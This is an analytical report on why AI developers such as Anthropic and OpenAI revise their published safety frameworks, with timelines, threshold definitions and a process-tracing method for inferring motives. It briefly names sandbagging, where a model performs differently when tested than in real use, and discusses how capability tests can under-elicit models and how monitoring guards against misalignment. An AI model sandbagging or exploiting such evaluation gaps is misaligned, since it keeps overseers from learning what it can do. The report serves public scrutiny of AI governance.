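# Why AI developers change their safety frameworks

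## What are safety frameworks, and when have they changed?

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer writes and publishes on how it tests its models for severe risks and which safeguards or limits follow from the results. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta had its own framework by spring 2025.

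These policies cover the most severe harms. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and it handles lesser harms through other policies. For severe harms, the frameworks are the main public statement of what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. Developers change them often. Anthropic issued nine versions in under three years, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own. Anyone who relies on a framework as a promise therefore has reason to ask why developers change them.

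### The parts of a framework

A developer begins by choosing which risks to track. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some risks that don't qualify go on a second list, which OpenAI studies without the same duties. Nuclear weapons are on this list because OpenAI cannot fully study them outside classified settings. The list also includes "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than in real use.

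For each risk it tracks, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model and security controls during development. At Critical, it needs the full safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

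OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may be near a threshold. It checks the results with slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker would find ways around refusals, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold based on "the totality of available evidence", including test scores.

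The safeguards a model then needs depend on whether the harm might come from a user or from the model itself. OpenAI can address malicious use by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to people it trusts. OpenAI can address misalignment, where the model would cause harm on its own, by monitoring the model's actions and limiting what the model can access. Separate security controls protect the model from theft and tampering.

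OpenAI and Anthropic both make the final decisions under their safety frameworks internally. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions on development and deployment. That officer and the chief executive also propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

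### A worked example: biological weapons

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have offered. Under its rule on biological weapons, roughly, OpenAI must first have security controls and safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard.

A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the condition concerns increasing the number of people who could do this. "Known" limits it to threats that already exist. Because the comparison is with 2021, a model that only repeats a textbook stays below the threshold, but one that can talk a beginner through a failed laboratory step may meet it.

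OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making such a weapon, from the idea and acquiring materials through to release. Some check whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work, and others check whether it can use tools to order precursor materials online. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the levels set in advance, the group may conclude that the model is below High. If they reach those levels, the group can find that the model has crossed the High threshold or ask for a deep dive first.

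If the group finds that the model is at High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different terms of release.

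A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. It had not specified them in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this threshold.

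Anthropic's threshold for the same danger is similar, covering models that significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. But since February 2026 the "then" half has come in two columns. In one, Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the security and misuse safeguards it first activated in May 2025. These include classifiers, which are automated filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. In the other, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

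A company can change a rule like this by moving the threshold, replacing the test, tightening or loosening the safeguards, or giving the decision to someone else. It can also keep the wording but interpret "sufficiently minimize" more leniently, which no change log would show.

### Voluntary, and open to revision

Most of these frameworks are voluntary. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and says it always intended the policy "to be a living document". OpenAI also called the Preparedness Framework a living document when it announced the second version, and said it expected to keep updating it. Both companies have therefore given notice that their frameworks may change, and have kept the right to change them by their own procedures. Anthropic's procedure does require it to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences.

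Laws have begun to cover some of the same subjects as safety frameworks, but companies mostly address them in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remained the company's own approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on thresholds of computing power. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents. Companies therefore remain largely free to change their voluntary frameworks.

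### The revisions so far

Anthropic and OpenAI both attach a change log to their frameworks, so their revisions are easier to date than most. The Anthropic entries below follow the log in the current RSP and the list of versions on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Their description of the original policy draws on the summary at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. The date of OpenAI's first version comes from the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

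| Date | Framework | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP v1.0 | First version: a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | First version: limits on deployment and development that depend on a model's risk level, and a Safety Advisory Group |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP v2.0 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; a new threshold for AI research; full assessments at intervals of six months instead of three |
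| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP v2.1 | A new threshold for weapons help to moderately resourced state programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Three tracked risks and two thresholds, High and Critical; persuasion removed; nuclear weapons moved to the research list |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP v2.2 | More kinds of insider excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
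| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.0 | Complete rewrite: company plans separate from industry recommendations; new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.1 | A clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.2 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers |
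| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.3 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.4 | The automated research threshold revised again; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Rewrite announced, without a new text |

Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, its assessments of the overall risk from its models. Its Roadmaps contain its safety goals, which the company describes as public targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments.

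Version 3.4 seems to be the latest RSP. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, and that section's headings all match log entries from April to July. The company has since changed its Roadmap, a plan made under the policy, but this did not change the policy's text. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it retired a goal on finding weaknesses in its own biological weapons filters, after meeting it ahead of the January 2027 target.

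It is less clear whether OpenAI has finished rewriting its framework. Its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said only that the company "will evolve" the framework. Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company, before or without public release) and external deployment. This looks like material for a new framework, but OpenAI did not label it as one, and no third version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026.

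By August, OpenAI already required new monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It adopted this rule but deferred adding it to the framework. A table of published versions does not show changes of this kind.

The age of a framework is also easy to misjudge. In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels, removing persuasion, and splitting a category called "model autonomy" into separate risks with different duties. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, understated this revision when he reported that most of the framework dates to December 2023.

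### How much a revision changes

The pace of revision has been uneven. Anthropic waited almost thirteen months before its first revision, then issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. OpenAI took sixteen months to get from the beta to version 2, and another sixteen to announce that it would replace version 2. Some of this difference may come from how the companies number versions, since Anthropic gives a new number even to small clarifications, which another company might hold until its next major revision.

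Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a safety framework has changed. RSP v2.2 amended a footnote, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. Before the revision, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Afterwards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which is a significant change for anyone mainly worried about an employee stealing the model.

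The threshold for automated research shows how much a definition can matter. In v3.0, one sign that a model had crossed it was AI squeezing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress in what AI systems can do or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in v3.1. According to the current text, if a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9, so doubling the rate means a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

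In Version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic's explanation, that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of runaway acceleration, is coherent, but a laboratory could by then owe much of its progress to AI and remain below this part of the threshold. A separate test, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, would still apply. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether Anthropic narrowed the rule or only spelled out what it had meant.

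A revision usually strengthens some provisions and weakens others, so whether a policy got weaker has to be judged provision by provision. In v2.0, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, but a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had triggered stronger safeguards, now triggered more testing instead. In v2.1, it added the threshold on state weapons programmes, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below.

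### What might drive the changes

A driver is a cause that makes a developer change its framework, or that shapes what the change says. Several can act on one revision, and the one that sets the date need not be the one that sets the wording. The candidates are these:

- Experience: a company applies its own rules for a while and finds that some of them do not work.
- New evidence of danger: a test result or an incident shows that models can do something the rules did not allow for.
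- New uses of models: people start to run them as autonomous agents, or inside the company, in settings the old text barely covered.
- Launches and thresholds: a model nears release or a capability threshold, and the company has to settle what its rule requires.
- Competition and revenue: safeguards cost time and money while rivals keep releasing models.
- Investors, parent companies and suppliers of computing power: those who fund or own a developer may want looser rules, or firmer ones.
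- Summits and laws: governments extract pledges or pass statutes, and companies write or amend their policies to fit.
- Politics: when governments come to care more about national competitiveness, as they did in 2025, weakening a promise may cost a company less.
- Staff changes: the people who argued for a provision leave, and nobody who remains defends it as hard.

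## How can outsiders tell why a company changed its policy?

Companies decide on policy changes in private. Outsiders see the new text, its date and usually the company's explanation, and have to infer the cause from these. They can rarely be sure of it, but some possible causes fit the record much better than others.

### The kinds of evidence

The reason a developer gives in public is the easiest evidence to find, and it is sometimes frank. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company's main justification was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that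 a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Staff and former staff may know who proposed a change and what the alternatives were, but they may have seen only part of the discussion. Someone who resigned after losing an argument is also unlikely to be neutral about it. Contracts can prevent others from speaking publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, found that only Anthropic had promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders may therefore learn little from a lack of complaints by staff at another company.

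Dates are easy to check, and they are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. An incident in June can't explain wording that the company finalized in May. But the company chooses when to publish, and it may have made the decision months before announcing it.

Outsiders can often learn more about a company's reasons from what it changed than from the date of the change, since different causes should affect different rules. Actions that hurt the company's business are also often more informative than the date. If a developer tightens a rule and then delays a product to comply with it, safety was probably among its reasons, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be less willing to accept the delay. If a company relaxes a rule and never uses the extra freedom, it probably didn't relax the rule to ship faster.

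Outsiders can also compare companies that faced the same pressure, such as competition. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how twelve developers' frameworks changed and found that only seven had a second labelled version. Competition alone cannot explain this difference, since every leading developer has rivals. The comparison is rough because some companies are much closer than others to the capabilities that their rules cover.

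### What each driver predicts

| Driver | What to expect if it caused the change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Changes to rules the company has already applied, after signs of trouble with them | The company had never used the rule |
| New evidence of danger | Changes confined to the risk concerned, soon after the finding | Changes to unrelated risks, or a draft older than the finding |
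| New uses of models | New text on agents or internal deployment, once these uses have grown | No new text on these uses |
| Launches and thresholds | Changes just before a release, to a rule that the new model would trigger | No coming model would trigger the rule |
| Competition and revenue | Loosening where rivals are looser | Loosening where rivals are stricter, or costly tightening that no rival has matched |
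| Investors, parent companies and compute suppliers | Changes soon after a deal, on matters the partner cares about | The same change at developers without such a partner |
| Summits and laws | Changes near a deadline, in the law's vocabulary | Changes on subjects that no pledge or law covers |
| Politics | Loosening at several companies after a government changes its priorities | Loosening that began before the political change |
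| Staff changes | A provision weakens after its main defender leaves | The defender left because the company had already decided |

If competition drives policy changes, we would expect companies to loosen their rules, but loosening is so common that a single instance is weak evidence of competition. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in Zhu's study, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. The evidence is stronger if a company loosens only the rules on which its rivals are looser.

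If new evidence prompted a policy change, the change should be limited to the rules that the evidence bears on. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer has reason to change its biological weapons rule but no obvious reason to relax its rule on cyberattacks. However, a company may save unrelated edits for the same revision, so the test result can explain the biological weapons change without explaining the others.

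The wording of a revision is probably a better guide than its date to whether a law prompted it. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has its own rules. With this many deadlines, a revision can easily fall near one by chance, but copied wording is less likely to be a coincidence. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate compliance framework follows California's statute almost verbatim where it promises to justify material updates within thirty days. The statute also has its own threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI replaced the "thousands" of deaths and grave injuries in its voluntary framework with the number 50, the statute would be the first explanation to check.

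### Process tracing

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask why a government went to war or passed a tax. They have only one case, so they can't run the statistics they would run on a thousand. Instead, they use a method called process tracing. They list rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left at every step toward the decision, and check the record for it.

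Some evidence works as a "hoop test", which can rule out an explanation but can't confirm it. For example, an incident can't have caused a revision if the company learned of the incident only after settling the text. If the company knew earlier, the incident remains a possible cause, along with every other explanation that fits the dates.

A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be surprising unless the hypothesis were true. One example would be an internal message with instructions for staff to remove a rule before a launch because a rival has no such rule. That message would be very hard to explain if competition had played no part in the change. Failing to find a smoking gun proves little, since outsiders seldom see internal messages. Most of the public evidence about safety frameworks is weaker and makes an explanation only somewhat more or less likely.

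Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop these categories. They argue that evidence always supports an explanation by degree, and only in comparison with a particular rival. Their main example is from Chile, where in 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly helped the rich. Fairfield argues that the opposition did so because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Officials told Fairfield that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. This is strong evidence against the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the agreement, because the institutions were the same when the earlier attempts failed. It is much weaker evidence against the theory that the right gave in because its supporters had less money at stake by 2005.

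AI developers have had rivals since before the first safety framework, so anyone who blames competition for a particular revision should be able to say what had changed by then, such as a rival's launch or the loss of a large customer.

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional company, Larch, loosens its framework the day before it launches a model. An outsider considers three explanations: competition, experience with the old rule, and new evidence about the risk. Before looking at the date, she gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are her "priors". For each explanation, she then asks how likely Larch would be to loosen its rules on that day if the explanation were true.

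She puts this at 0.3 if competition was the cause, because a company worried about its rivals would want the rule gone before the launch. She puts it at 0.1 if experience was the cause, because experience could lead to a change at any time. If the cause was new evidence of danger, she puts it at 0.05, because such evidence would more often lead to tightening. She then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the matching chance and dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.17. The results are her "posteriors", the probabilities after taking the date into account.

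| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this evidence | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| New evidence | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Competition is now the most likely explanation, but it still has more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, like sound. The date is three times as likely if competition explains the change as if experience does, or about 5 decibels. They call a difference of that size clearly noticeable, and reserve "decisive" for about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one.

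The inputs are judgements, because nobody has a list of companies whose real motives are known and can count how often each motive leads to looser rules before a launch. If the outsider thought that experience had a 0.2 chance of producing this timing, the probability of competition would fall to 0.57. If she kept her original estimates of how likely each motive was to produce the timing, but began with probabilities of 0.2 for competition and 0.6 for experience, both would end up at 0.46. Her estimates should also depend on how often Larch releases models, because a company that releases one every few weeks will often change its policy just before a launch by coincidence.

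Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this problem and warn that numbers can make vague beliefs look precise. They think the method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. For example, two readers of Larch's revision may find that they agree about the launch date and differ only in how cynical they were at the start.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the three explanations is true, but several can be true at once. Larch may have learned from experience that its rule was slow and expensive, and cared about the expense because a rival was catching up. If either had been missing, it might have kept the rule. Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing mixed motives into separate hypotheses, such as "mostly competition", "both about equally" and "mostly experience". This fixes the calculation, but someone then has to decide what "mostly" means and estimate what evidence each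 mixture would produce.

### Where the evidence falls short

Sometimes a policy change has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. Suppose a rule is unworkable, a rival has just launched a better model, and a new law has made the rule redundant. A natural test is to ask whether the company would have made the change without a given cause. Here it would have done so without any one of them, so the test wrongly rules out all three. A company that faced only one of these pressures would be a useful comparison, if such a company exists.

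Companies also choose which reasons to give knowing that regulators, customers, investors and employees will read them. Saying that a rule didn't work offends fewer of these readers than saying that it was costing the company sales. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely the source would be to make it if each explanation were true.

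Suppose Larch says that its old rule had proved unworkable. It would very likely say this if it were true (probability 0.9), but it might well also say it if it were worried about rivals (0.6), and it would seldom say it if it had new evidence (0.2). The statement therefore lowers the probability that competition explains the change only from 0.71 to 0.65, and raises the probability that experience does from 0.24 to 0.33. If the chief executive repeats the explanation in an interview, that adds almost no evidence, since anyone who had read the announcement would expect it.

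A company's silence about a possible reason is harder to interpret. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators, borrows the example of feeling for coins in a pocket: if you feel none, there are probably none, because you would expect to feel any that were there. But outsiders shouldn't expect a company to volunteer an unflattering reason, so its failure to mention competition is only weak evidence that competition played no part.

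Companies often don't say what they changed, let alone why. Zhu examined revisions that came with some public account and found that readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from that account alone. For about half of these, the company had at least mentioned the commitment or the general class it belonged to. For the rest, 30% of all material changes, it had mentioned neither. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

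Companies also failed to identify a larger share of weakenings (70%) than of strengthenings (52%). Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. Under "structural secrecy", the people who write a change log record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain the gaps, but not why companies omit weakenings more often. Under "decoupling", organisations present outsiders with commitments that differ from what they do, and are quieter about what they loosen, which fits the difference better. Zhu still infers no intent, since the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new features. The exact percentages need some caution, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

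Practice can also change before the text does. In its original framework, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluation scores and that it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, alleges that OpenAI ignored the audit promise and the fine-tuning part of the testing promise while both were still in the text. If so, OpenAI had already decided against the audits when it replaced that promise in spring 2025 with outside review at its own discretion, and an outsider looking for the cause would need to look at earlier events.

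Outsiders have few ways to catch a company reinterpreting its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of the twelve developers it assessed 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. Without numbers, developers are free to reinterpret what their thresholds mean. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

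### Why stated reasons still count

Companies' own explanations are still worth considering, because a large developer can now break the law by lying about its safety policy. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their legally required framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

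That is a small sum for such companies, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It is also unclear whether a company would violate the law by giving one true reason and leaving out a more important one. Still, company lawyers have reason to remove an explanation that internal documents would contradict, so companies are more likely to give a selective account than an invented one.

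The law may also make companies say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that developers might avoid the subject of catastrophic risk altogether, because they can't be sued over statements they never made. Zhu's figures don't show that the duty to justify changes has made companies' accounts more complete. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five completed after. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance.

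Employees are another check on a company's explanation. Many of them may know why it changed a rule, and some took the job because they care about safety. A company that gave a false explanation would risk leaks and resignations, and could lose the trust of the staff who have to apply the new policy. The risk is smaller if only a few executives discussed the real reason.

California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the AGORA text. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Other staff can still use the state's general whistleblower law to report violations. The new protections are for reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the state's public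 records law doesn't apply to reports from covered employees. An employee could therefore object through these channels without the public hearing of it.

A company's stated reasons deserve more weight when they embarrass it than when they flatter it. Anthropic's admission that its old rules discouraged it from declaring thresholds is fairly good evidence that the problem was real, since the company had little to gain from inventing it. Its appeal to competition is more ambiguous, because the company admits to commercial pressure but also puts much of the blame on rivals.

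Legal investigations may eventually provide better evidence. In late September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public and had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state has yet to prove these allegations. If the case goes to trial, outsiders may be able to read internal messages from the months before OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework.

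## What did companies learn from applying their own frameworks?

Companies often say that they revised a framework because of what they learned from using it. Anthropic expected this from the start, and in its first RSP compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", since it would have to act on some provisions before it could specify others. But finding a fault in a rule doesn't settle how to fix it. If testers miss a deadline, a company can extend the deadline or hire more testers, and truthfully cite experience either way. Each change should therefore be judged by whether the problem required the remedy that the company chose.

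### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic published v2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed v1.0. It found four ways it had not met the policy's literal requirements, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days late, and said that its teams had used the extra time to improve the tests.

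In v2.0, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six. A three-day delay doesn't justify that change. A reader commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' commitments, pointed out that the old rule seemed to set a deadline for finishing the tests. That is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, but Anthropic could have set a date for starting them instead. Anthropic's broader reason, according to the v2.0 change log, was that the three-month schedule pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. If so, a longer interval was reasonable, though hiring more testers might also have worked.

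Six months was not a firm limit either, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a new round was due without saying how often. Stein-Perlman noted that it could check after five and a half months, find that no round was due, and not check again for another two months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention, and thought six months was fine for now but would be too long once models were closer to being dangerous.

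The second shortfall concerned tests of autonomy. Under v1.0, a model needed stronger safeguards if it succeeded at more than half of a class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The policy listed placeholder tasks, which Anthropic replaced without amending the policy. The company thought the new tasks were better but conceded that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment.

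Outsiders found this part of the policy confusing too. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating the threshold as a mere warning line, but withdrew the accusation after another reader went through the text and concluded that the threshold applied to the whole class of tasks, of which Anthropic's five were only a sample. The reader still thought those five tasks made a poor early warning. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of five picked at random, so it could easily look safer than it is.

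In v2.0, Anthropic gave the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive the power to interpret ambiguous passages, and said it would aim to clarify them in the next version. It also stopped naming tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It could have dealt with this problem without giving up fixed tests, by letting staff replace a test as long as they published the new one, with its pass mark, before running it. Outsiders could then still have checked whether a model had passed.

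The third problem was that some tests lacked basic "elicitation" techniques, which help a model perform as well as it can. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing before it answers. In best-of-N, it makes several attempts and the testers keep the best one. An attacker could use both, so tests without them may underestimate the danger.

Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman doubted this and quoted an earlier Anthropic report on Claude 3, in which testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy then wrote that the under-elicitation was significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. This narrower defence is more plausible, although the estimate of the model's distance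 from the thresholds came partly from the same weak tests.

Anthropic started tracking these gaps. Under v2.0, testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could get out of a model, and at minimum had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. But Anthropic dropped v1.0's rule that set elicitation effort at 1% of compute. The new standard was more ambitious and harder to check. Anthropic had found that its tests were too weak, which was a good reason to raise the minimum effort but not an obvious reason to remove the 1% figure.

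The last shortfall involved a safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to establish a sixfold "buffer" in effective compute between a model and a dangerous capability, so that a model that passed would still be safe after much more training. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to show this, and it said no available technique could predict such a margin with confidence. In v2.0, it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of testing.

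Anthropic had good reason to drop a rule that it didn't know how to follow. But when a company can't tell how far its models are from danger, the cautious response is to test more often, and Anthropic chose to test less often. By a rough calculation, less frequent testing called for a larger buffer than the old one. In v2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training, such as better prompting, were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or a factor of about 1.32 in three months and 1.73 in six. Under v1.0, a model could therefore gain a factor of up to 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 between tests, which a sixfold buffer would cover. Under v2.0, it could gain up to 4 × 1.73 = 6.9, which would exceed that buffer. Anthropic did allow its Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model that was only just below a threshold, but didn't require the officer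 to do so.

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track its compliance. It acted on both conclusions. For example, it gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and required the Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board on substantial ones. But the review's findings don't fully support the call for flexibility. The review found one rule that Anthropic couldn't follow, one that was unclear, one deadline it had narrowly missed and some tests that weren't good enough. The inadequate tests, at least, were a reason to adopt a stricter rule.

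Some sceptics came to support more flexible commitments. Stein-Perlman first objected that the new ASL-3 security standard was too vague, but later decided that nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best, so promising specific ones would waste resources. He added that a strong version of the looser approach would need outside auditors. Anthropic promised outside reviews in v2.0, but only of its procedures.

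Two of the changes in v2.0 did not come out of the review, though both may have been right. Anthropic decided that the level of autonomous replication it had originally chosen as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards didn't require them. None of its models had reached that level, so this was a new judgement about the threat, not a lesson from applying the rule. Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect models under its basic security standard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs, saying that these models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

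### A threshold that readers could take in two ways

In v3.1 of its framework, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research because readers couldn't tell whether it referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Either meaning would have resolved the ambiguity, and Anthropic chose progress, which is harder to double. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so researchers who are twice as productive will usually make less than twice the progress.

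The choice mattered five days after v3.1 took effect, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic mentioned a roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what this figure meant and how far Anthropic endorsed it. Taken at face value, the figure would have put the model well over the threshold under the interpretation that Anthropic had just rejected. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not equate doubled productivity with doubled progress, and found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

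There is good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the favourable reading for Mythos, although the timing looks suspicious. Eighteen months earlier, in v2.0, Anthropic had defined the same kind of acceleration by the growth in effective compute, which is a measure of progress rather than productivity. It put normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year meant growth by a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

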